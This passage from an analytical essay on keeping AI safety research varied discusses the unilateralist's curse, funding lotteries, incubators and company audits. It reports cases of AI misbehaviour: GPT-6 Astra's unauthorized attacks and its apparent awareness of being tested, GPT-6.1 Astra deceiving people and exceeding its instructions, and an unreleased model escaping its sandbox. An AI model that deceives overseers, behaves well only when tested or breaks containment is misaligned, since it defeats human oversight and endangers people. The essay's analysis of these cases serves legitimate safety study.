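The result also depends on organizations using everyone's judgment. If the optimists run both mixed organizations and ignore the pessimists, each organization decides by averaging its two optimists' judgments. The chance that at least one acts is then 75%, compared with 50% in the sorted field, because optimists control two organizations instead of one.

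Sorting also does better when a project is good but people could easily overlook its value. Suppose the true value is 0.1 and the two camps have the same biases as before. At least one organization acts 99% of the time in the sorted field and 82% of the time in the mixed one. Many research projects are probably like this, since a failure does little harm and a success could be very valuable. For these projects, it helps that the most enthusiastic group can go ahead without persuading anyone else. That freedom is dangerous when the project is releasing a model that might harm people.

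Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also applies in reverse, when any one party can block a project. If a good project has a true value of +1 and either organization can veto it, the sorted field blocks it half the time and the mixed field blocks it 4.5% of the time. Organizations with extreme views are therefore a problem whether one party alone can start a harmful project or stop a useful one.

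### When a failure looks like a success

For choices between theories, Kitcher assumed that a theory is true if it overcomes all its known problems, an assumption he called "very optimistic". He acknowledged in a footnote that clever people can keep a false theory looking plausible, but he thought, based on some preliminary algebra, that this would often make little difference to the results.

In alignment, nobody may find out that a method fails on more capable models until people depend on it. Suppose an approach has a 20% chance of working and an 8% chance of passing every available test without working. If ten organizations each try a different approach, and the outcomes are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one approach works. But there is a 57% chance that at least one organization has an approach that passes the tests but doesn't work. If every organization that passes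 the tests releases its system, the variety of approaches has made a disaster much more likely.

If the field instead chose at random among the approaches that passed, it would end up with a sound one 69% of the time and a flawed one 28% of the time. Trying more approaches wouldn't improve the ratio of sound to flawed choices, because each success would be just as likely to be false. A second test that caught nine out of ten false successes would raise the chance of a sound choice to 87% and lower the chance of a flawed one to 3%. Variety therefore becomes more valuable as the field's tests improve.

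Developers already have trouble interpreting such tests. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) relates that the model created fake identities and delivered malicious code in simulations, and made unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so it might behave better in reality, but the institute's Robert Kirk noted that it also attacked targets it had described as real. A model that recognizes tests could just as easily behave well only during them.

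A like-minded organization may be less likely to look for this kind of explanation, for the reasons Longino gives. But adding people with different views helps only if someone can devise a test that can distinguish the two explanations.

### When there is no time for variety

A field may also have to act before it knows which approach works. The comparison Kitcher made for the chemists of 1787 has a general form, which makes it possible to see when that matters. Dividing is better if

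p·u2 > (q1 − q2)·u1

Here q1 and q2 are the probabilities of the leading theory and its rival, u1 is the value of unanimity behind the true theory (−u1 behind the false one), u2 is the smaller value of a settled dispute, and p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems by the time the community has to judge. (This form of the condition assumes that there are enough people to give both theories a full trial.)

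Suppose u1 is 1, u2 is 0.6, the leading approach to alignment has a 0.7 chance of being right, and its rival has a 0.3 chance. Suppose also that p is 0.9 if the field has ten years and 0.3 if it has two.

| Time left | Value of dividing | Value of committing at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 0.54 | 0.40 | Divide |
| Two years | 0.18 | 0.40 | Commit |

A short deadline favors immediate commitment here because the field has a clear favorite. With two years left, everyone should work on the leading approach only if its probability is above 0.59. If the evidence were as close as it was for Kitcher's chemists, dividing the field would still be better. AI safety researchers disagree so much about which approach is best that many could accept a short deadline and still want to divide.

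In the condition, an unsettled dispute is worth 0 because it leaves the community no worse off than when it started. That value seems too high if companies will build superintelligent AI at the deadline whether or not the dispute is settled. If an unsettled dispute is as bad as working on the wrong approach, it is worth −1, and dividing with two years left is worth 0.18 − 0.70 = −0.52. The field should then commit even when the evidence is nearly balanced.

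But backing the wrong approach could be worse than staying undecided. Researchers who are confident in a flawed method may encourage companies to go ahead, while undecided researchers may at least warn them. If the outcome when everyone backs the wrong approach is worth −5, committing to the favorite, which has a 0.7 chance of being right, has an expected value of 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8. Dividing is again the better choice, at −0.52.

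So people who expect dangerous systems soon don't all have the same reason to want variety. Someone who expects them within two years, thinks one approach is clearly the most promising, and believes any serious attempt is better than none should want most of the field to work on that approach. That would be hard to arrange if many organizations were full of people committed to other approaches.

### Separate research and shared decisions

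Supporters of segregation can accept most of this and still argue for dividing researchers into organizations by view, as long as the organizations decide jointly whether to build or release a dangerous system. In the eight-person example, pooling decisions did better than mixing organizations. If the two sorted organizations kept their staff and opinions but averaged all eight estimates before acting, the chance of a mistake would fall from 50% to 0.2%.

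Bostrom and colleagues recommend something similar, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". They suggest that people in a unilateralist situation could follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or even let the tallest person decide. The last suggestion isn't serious, but it would remove the curse, because an arbitrary person is no more likely to err in favor of the project than against it. A majority vote works considerably better because one person's wild overestimate can't decide the result.

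Scientists have made a joint decision like this at least once. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss the dangers. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Scientists could take part without giving up their own views of the risk. But the agreement covered experiments as well as their applications, because the experiments themselves seemed dangerous.

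AI has the same difficulty, because a model can cause harm before anyone releases it. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as one reason for greater caution. By September, OpenAI had concluded in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it. If both training and release needed approval, shared decisions would reach well into the research that was supposed to stay separate.

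Publishing is another step that one group can take on behalf of everyone. A safety team might describe a dangerous ability in order to warn people, and so help someone else build it. Several models in earlier sections support open sharing, but they don't include discoveries that are harmful to share.

The result also depends on who gets to vote. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some people can't carry out a project only because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the means to do it. Excluding them biases the vote in the project's favor. This is a serious problem for a segregated AI field. If most pessimists work at organizations that refuse to build powerful AI, a vote among the builders will mostly reflect the opinions of optimists. The pessimists would need a formal role in the decision, and the builders may have little reason to give them one.

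Other people think society should encourage unilateral action. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that following their principle might not have improved the past. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably opposed leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that past societies may have suppressed independent thinkers so strongly that a bias toward acting alone did some good. Both replies are reasonable but hard to test. For AI, the objection seems much stronger as a defense of someone who pursues an unpopular research idea or reports a danger than of a company that wants to release a system others consider unsafe.

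### Safety judgments inside the companies

A developer can also bring in more cautious judgment by employing people who might say no to a release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests. It deceived people more than earlier models did and was more inclined to exceed its instructions. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so the company had a good deal to lose by waiting.

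This is some evidence for having safety staff inside a developer, since outside critics couldn't have run the tests or stopped the release. It is weaker evidence for mixing views of the risk, because an optimist who had agreed in advance to a minimum standard might have made the same decision, and the public accounts don't describe how worried the people involved were.

Jackson thinks that OpenAI probably made the right decision, but that no private company should be making it. Some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and companies that were behind had strong reasons to release their own models anyway. The unilateralist's curse supports this concern. With four developers and a project worth −1, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 50%. If one developer becomes perfectly cautious, the chance falls only to 40%.

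In early December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to have more people check their work, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By December 31, each is to have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor model safety. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, and each company aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

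How much this helps with the curse depends on what the auditors can do. The table applies Bostrom and colleagues' model to six developers, each considering a project worth −1. It assumes that developers and auditors are unbiased and make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.

| Who decides | Chance that at least one developer goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Each developer alone | 65% |
| Each developer, after averaging its estimate with its auditor's | 39% |
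| Each developer, but its auditor has a veto | 14% |
| All six developers, by averaging their estimates | 0.7% |

An auditor with a veto is far more useful than one who only gives advice. Little would be lost by giving auditors a veto in this example, because if the project were worth +1, at least one developer would almost certainly still go ahead. The agreement as reported gives the auditors no veto. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays may also share its blind spots, in which case these figures would overstate the benefit of auditing.

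Even after six separate audits, the six developers would still make their decisions separately. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed that developers agree on shared limits to how capable AI can become, with safeguards in place before each increase. That would be closer to the last row of the table. Sam Altman had also discussed a coordinated pause with rival companies, though *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) notes that agreement might be difficult. If a pause worth +1 requires all six developers to join, and each joins only if it judges the pause worthwhile, the chance that it happens is 35%, because one overly pessimistic estimate of its value is enough to prevent it.

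Anthropic has slowed down without waiting for other companies. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (Landymore 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Governments can intervene too. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages (Stan 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). A national government can overrule the most optimistic company in its own country, but the whole world may then face the risk that the most optimistic government accepts.

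Some people think safety researchers shouldn't work at these companies. Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn them into products, and that research on dangerous abilities can inspire others to build them. Managers can move safety staff to other work. Having safety staff may also make a company look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers and influence politicians. Ellen would rather have the whole AI safety community withdraw its support for the companies, because a single person's refusal achieves little.

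80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, disagreed and continued to list jobs at AI companies. Another commenter replied to Ellen that someone less concerned about safety would take the job instead. The commenter also thought that people in an organization tend to converge in their beliefs, so an employee who argues persuasively that AI is dangerous can change the organization's views. The case for segregation starts from the same premise but concludes that people with unusual views need protection from their colleagues. Both could be right, because a persuasive pessimist may make a company more cautious while gradually becoming more optimistic.

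Even a few pessimists could change a company's decisions if it gives their judgments equal weight. Suppose ten people decide whether to launch the project from the eight-person example. If all ten are optimists, they go ahead half the time. Replacing one with a pessimist lowers the chance of a launch to 26%, and replacing three lowers it to 3%. If the pessimists have no influence, the chance stays near 50% and Ellen's concern about appearances becomes more serious, because the company gains a reputation for caution without acting more cautiously.

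The GPT-6.1 Astra decision suggests that safety staff at OpenAI had some influence in September 2026. It doesn't show that they could stop a release when a rival was about to overtake the company. Even if they could, Ellen's objection that their research also helps build more capable systems would apply.

Many AI safety organizations don't face this choice, because they don't build powerful AI. A small group working on a mathematical theory of alignment can be as like-minded as it wants, because if the theory fails, the group has mostly wasted its own time. The danger arises if its members persuade a developer that a flawed theory works, or if everyone who doubts it has gone to work somewhere else.

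## How could the field keep its bets distinct without sorting people by belief?

A group that hires only people who share its outlook can keep an unpopular approach going, but its critics then work somewhere else. The field could instead directly fund a range of approaches, or ask people who agree with each other to work on different ones.

### Funders who spread their money

Most researchers can work only on what somebody will pay for, so a funder can spread effort without changing anyone's mind. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* adds a funder to a model like Weisberg and Muldoon's, in which research projects are squares on a map. Simulated researchers spend two to seven years on a project, then apply for a grant to move to the best neighboring square. They compete with newcomers who propose projects at random places on the map, and about one applicant in five gets a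 grant.

Avin compared five ways of choosing among the applicants.

- An all-knowing funder picks the most valuable projects. No real funder could do this, so it serves as a benchmark.
- Peer review picks the most valuable projects among those within two squares of earlier work, because reviewers can't judge anything less familiar.
- A lottery ignores value altogether.
- A closed shop keeps paying the original researchers and admits nobody else.
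- A half-and-half rule gives half the grants by peer review and half by lottery among projects too unfamiliar to review.

On maps of at least 100 by 100 squares, the lottery did much better than peer review over 50 simulated years. Peer review kept funding work on hills that researchers had already found, while the lottery let newcomers find others. In some runs, a major discovery also lowered the value of similar projects and created a new hill elsewhere. In those runs, the lottery and the half-and-half rule did about as well on large maps as the all-knowing funder.

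The lottery's advantage depends on reviewers being short-sighted. It beat peer review when reviewers could judge projects two or three squares away, and the half-and-half rule still did better than peer review at four or five. Avin cites a study in which real grant proposals scored best when about half their key terms were new to the literature, and far worse when more than 70% were. This is consistent with real reviewers having a fairly short range of vision.

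The lottery also loses experienced researchers, because few get a second grant. Avin's simulation doesn't capture this drawback because all its researchers are equally able. Avin warns against basing policy on a single idealized model.

Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, objected that Avin's newcomers are unusually helpful because their ideas are unrelated to anyone else's. In Sakamoto's version, 20 scientists share a budget. Part of it goes to the five who did best in the last round, and the rest goes either to five lottery winners or in equal shares to everybody. The two methods did about equally well when newcomers came from other fields, but equal shares did clearly better when newcomers came from existing laboratories and started where their teachers were.

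This is because someone in an unpromising part of the map needs time to cross it. If 60% of the money goes to the top performers, Sakamoto's formula implies that such a person can stay for about ten rounds on average under equal shares, but only about three under the lottery.

AI safety looks more like the second case, since many newcomers train under established mentors. Small, steady grants to a few unusual groups may therefore do more for variety than a lottery. But Sakamoto acknowledges that a very small grant may not pay for any research, and experiments on large AI models are expensive.

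Some funders have tried lotteries. New Zealand's Health Research Council began its "Explorer Grants" in 2013, and *Mavericks and Lotteries* (Avin 2018) lists two more programs that adopted random selection in 2017. In one of these, run by the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany, staff filter out weak proposals, a panel awards half the money, and a lottery awards the rest, according to Research Professional News' *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery*. This is close to Avin's half-and-half rule. These programs show that a lottery is practical, but not that it leads to better science.

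Peer review already involves a good deal of luck. Sakamoto describes an Australian study that resampled reviewers' scores 1,000 times to create hypothetical panels. Of 620 proposals that had won funding, only 255 would have won it every time.

Suppose an AI safety funder gets 50 proposals a year and can afford ten. If it always picks its ten favorites, an approach it underrates never gets a grant. If it picks five and draws the other five at random from the remaining 45, that approach has an 11% chance of a grant each year and about a 45% chance over five years. The funder can no longer be sure of supporting its sixth to tenth choices, but it probably couldn't rank those very accurately anyway.

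### What a funder can reasonably do

Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, reviewed the mechanisms that preserve variety in models of scientific communities and asked which ones a real community could and should use. They thought slowing communication, for instance by holding fewer conferences or publishing journals more slowly, would generally do more harm than good. They also advised against encouraging stubbornness or confirmation bias.

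Wu and O'Connor preferred to have funders coordinate. Funders would give most of the money to the leading approach, smaller amounts to others, and long-term grants to laboratories that might otherwise have to work on whatever is popular. Where experts disagree about what is promising, a funder could hold a lottery that gives favored approaches better odds. Wu and O'Connor thought lotteries suit problems where getting the right answer matters more than getting it quickly, so people who expect dangerous AI within two years have less reason to want one.

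Two more of their proposals avoid sorting anyone by belief. One is to promote the work of researchers whose colleagues tend to ignore them, since these researchers learn from everyone else's results as well as their own. The other is to require companies to share their research, perhaps after a period of secrecy. A strict rule might discourage companies from doing the research at all, which would be a serious drawback in AI safety.

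Coordination is easier with few funders, and one funder gives more than half the money in AI safety. But to coordinate the field, that funder needs to know what everyone is working on. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra was the only person at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, who worked mainly on funding technical safety research. Manifund now lists the equivalent of 70 full-time staff at Coefficient Giving working on AI safety, so a shortage of people is probably no longer the main obstacle.

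It is less clear that the other funders would correct its mistakes. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, wrote in reply to Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that some others seemed to take cues from Open Philanthropy. Oliver Habryka, who built the system that the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to choose grants, said in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that the fund had been risk averse. Several funders also back the same organizations. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research group's supporters. The funders may have judged FAR.AI independently, but an approach that none of them likes has few other sources of funding.

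New donors may help by making funding less concentrated. According to *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, Anthropic employees beyond its co-founders have pledged shares that could be worth billions of dollars. But people who worked at the same company may well favor similar research.

A dominant funder could also give part of its budget to "regrantors", who each decide alone how to spend a share. If it chose regrantors who disagreed with it and with each other, their different beliefs would help keep effort spread out, as claim B proposes, without anyone having to work in a like-minded organization.

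### Training people to think differently

Funders can't support an approach that nobody has thought of. In 2022, Refine, a three-month research incubator hosted by the AI safety company Conjecture, tried to produce alignment researchers with radically different agendas. Refine's founder thought that other training programs passed on their mentors' assumptions about the problem, and so gave the participants a generalist mentor instead of specialists.

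Refine's five participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on what makes alignment hard to study. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas, got criticism and wrote up the results. They had a stipend and free housing.

In *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), the founder scored the program 0 out of 5 on its target. Two participants were pursuing their own research bets, but these weren't radically different from existing ones. Of the other three, one was still developing a bet, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training before working on alignment. The participants had published about 25 forum posts in total, and all said they would highly recommend the program.

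The founder's first explanation was recruitment. Refine had advertised on websites and chat groups popular with effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that did much to start the field. Its applicants were alike in many ways, and it was not going to find a linguist or a sociologist there. Refine also hadn't selected strongly enough for people who could generate their own ideas, learn from mistakes and put up with the hardships of independent research, and each participant needed to improve in at least one of these respects. The founder also thought the program should have begun with a brief overview of existing research and exercises in finding its flaws.

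Later the founder came to doubt Refine's goal itself, and there was no second cohort. Training people to find new approaches leaves the next generation to work out what would solve alignment, which makes more sense if there is plenty of time. The founder already had a plan for working on that question directly, and other training programs had started since Refine began.

Five people are too few to show that an incubator can't work, and the founder counted results within weeks, though a radical research agenda may take years to develop. The point about recruitment is more persuasive. A program that wants unusual ideas should probably start with people who have unusual training, such as in linguistics, which may matter much more than their views on the risk.

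AFFINE, a month-long seminar in 2026, was based on a similar diagnosis but used a different method. Its organizers think pressure for quick results pushes newcomers into existing lines of work, so they told the 30 participants not to aim for anything they could finish in a month. Participants taught each other, using an app to announce which topics they could explain. They rated the seminar's effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6 out of 10, and a month later were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people they had met there.

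AFFINE's organizers admitted that they couldn't measure freer thinking, the outcome they most wanted, and they gave no count of new research agendas. The ratings don't show whether AFFINE did better than Refine. Most AFFINE participants had a technical or scientific background, and spending a month together and then staying in touch could even make them think more alike.

### More organizations

In 2023, shortly after founding the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Marius Hobbhahn argued that the field needed many more such organizations. He guessed that there were between two and twenty times as many capable people as places for them. He thought existing organizations were growing too slowly to absorb the rest, and that little would be lost if a new one failed, because most of the people it hired would otherwise not have worked on safety.

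Hobbhahn also argued for spreading bets, since nobody can predict which researchers will matter. The best could work together later, once there was more evidence about their work. This is much like transient diversity, and it doesn't require each organization's members to agree about the risk.

But Hobbhahn told founders that they didn't need a great agenda at first and could begin by replicating someone else's. Although this is sensible advice for learning to do research, ten new organizations that follow it might not add any new bets to the field.

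The funders who replied were cautious about new organizations. Cotra wrote that Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organization than for supporting the same person's career, because new organizations with inexperienced founders often led to complications. The manager at the Long-Term Future Fund expected to favor independent researchers and existing grantees over most new organizations.

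Founders have more help now. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a 2025 essay by someone who helps run the training program MATS, names several incubators, including Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab and Halcyon Futures. In the discussion below the essay, its author counted about 150 organizations that promote AI safety. The essay also calls for more incubators of research agendas and cites Refine as a model, despite Refine's score.

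One critic agreed that more people should found organizations but expected many of the new ones to end up selling training environments to large AI companies. The author knew of only two such startups, but the critic predicted many more and thought the market would reward them but not good judgment about AI risk. If so, new organizations could drift toward the same customers and the same kind of work.

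The two also disagreed about whether growth had lowered the quality of MATS participants. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and the author said that measures of technical ability had risen. The critic thought participants now understood less about why AI might be dangerous. They may both be right. The author described a shift from theoretical mentors toward empirical ones who mostly want people with strong research skills, so the program could have become more selective while producing less variety.

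In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders of AI safety organizations. Manifund reports that the project offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million and lists initiatives the funder would like to see. The project could start neglected work quickly if the list includes any. But if most founders choose from the list, dozens of new organizations could reflect one funder's judgment.

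### Agreeing to work on different things

A community can also get variety by agreeing on who does what. Wu and O'Connor describe an ideal arrangement in which a few laboratories always test the less promising options and report back to everyone else. Nobody has to believe in those options. Universities usually can't assign topics this way, but the companies and nonprofits that employ most AI safety researchers can.

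Kitcher's doubt that truth-seekers would work on a theory they thought was probably false applies less to people who mainly want the problem solved. The best split for the 100 chemists in the molecule example puts 59 on crystallography and 41 on guesswork. At that split, an extra person helps either method about equally, so a chemist who doesn't care who finds the structure has no reason to refuse guesswork. AI safety researchers who care mostly about the outcome are in much the same position.

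They may still worry about their careers. If only the people who used the successful method share the prize, each of the 41 guessworkers has about a 0.0043 chance of winning it, compared with 0.0080 for each of the other 59 chemists. For the two jobs to be equally attractive, successful guessworkers would have to receive nearly twice as much per person. Wu and O'Connor suggest compensating people who take such risks. Sharing the prize among all 100 chemists would also work, since nobody could then gain by changing methods.

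Doubters might also do worse work. Wu and O'Connor warn that steering scientists away from the projects they prefer could reduce their productivity and focus. But if the 41 scientists doing guesswork got only half as much done as enthusiasts would, the community's chance of success would fall from 0.65 to 0.60, still well above the 0.50 it would have if everyone did crystallography. The loss would be larger if guesswork needed a critical mass of effort.

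A bigger danger is that doubters will stop too early, or miss a promising result because they don't expect one. Believers like du Toit are less likely to make these mistakes. An agreement about roles should therefore specify how long people will keep going and what would count as a fair trial.

### Setting a date to compare results

Zollman's example of four medical researchers shows how much a fixed term can help. Suppose C and D, the two who believed in the new treatment, each promise to test it ten times before all four pool their results, and everyone then follows the old rules. If the new treatment is better, the chance that they abandon it falls from 44% to about 24%, which is lower than the 30% chance when they never share results.

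C and D could even share results with each other along the way, because the benefit comes from the promise to continue, not from secrecy. But the promise wastes effort when the new treatment is worse, because C and D then run at least 20 experiments on it, whereas under the old rules they would have stopped after about ten on average.

Secrecy is useful for catching errors. Wu and O'Connor give the example of the Event Horizon Telescope, which made images of a black hole. Four teams each tested a different method on practice data, used it to turn the telescope's data into an image, and worked in isolation until they compared results. Their images were similar, which was reassuring because no team could have copied another's mistake. The teams weren't defending rival theories, so the example is better evidence that secrecy helps catch errors than that it keeps unpopular ideas alive.

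An AI safety organization could use the same arrangement for its own teams, though this would duplicate some work and cause some delay. It would need an exception for emergencies, so that a team that discovers a model can escape its sandbox reports this immediately instead of waiting until the end of the quarter.

Individuals can do something similar by writing down their judgments before a meeting. Suppose 11 colleagues are deciding whether a neglected approach deserves a team, and each has separate evidence that points the right way 60% of the time. If they speak in turn and take earlier speakers into account, anyone who hears one side get two votes ahead has reason to join it. On average, fewer than four people's evidence then affects the decision, and the group is right about 69% of the time. If everyone writes down a view first, the majority is right about 75% of the time.

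Writing first improves accuracy only slightly, but it also shows who is in the minority. A typical written vote would split seven to four, and a director would know of four people who might like to work on the losing approach. After a spoken discussion, the same group could look almost unanimous. People should write down their reasons as well as their verdicts, because the Munich students who found that they preferred the same pilot had little left to discuss.

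The table compares these methods with segregation. Its entries are rough judgments, and those for agreed roles and fixed dates rely more on small worked examples than on evidence from real organizations.

| Method | Keeps approaches alive | Exposes errors | Allows later agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations sorted by risk view | Fairly well, but only if different views lead to different approaches | Poorly within each organization, better if outsiders check its work | Poorly if the organizations distrust each other |
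| Funder with long-term grants for minority approaches | Well, for approaches the funder knows about | Fairly well if the funder pays for independent checks | Well, because the funder can move its money |
| Partly random grants | Well for unfamiliar ideas, less well for projects that need renewal | Little direct effect | Fairly well |
| Incubators and seminars | Unproven, and Refine missed its target | Fairly well if they recruit from other fields | Little direct effect |
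| More organizations | Only if they don't copy existing agendas | Fairly well if some of them test others' work | Harder as the number of groups grows |
| Agreed roles | Well, if people have secure funding and a fixed term | Well, because doubters remain colleagues | Well, because nobody has to give up a belief |
| Written judgments before discussion | A little, by showing who supports a minority approach | Well | Well |
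| Separate work until a set date | Well until the date, uncertain afterward | Well, especially if the teams use different methods | Well, because everyone has agreed when to compare |
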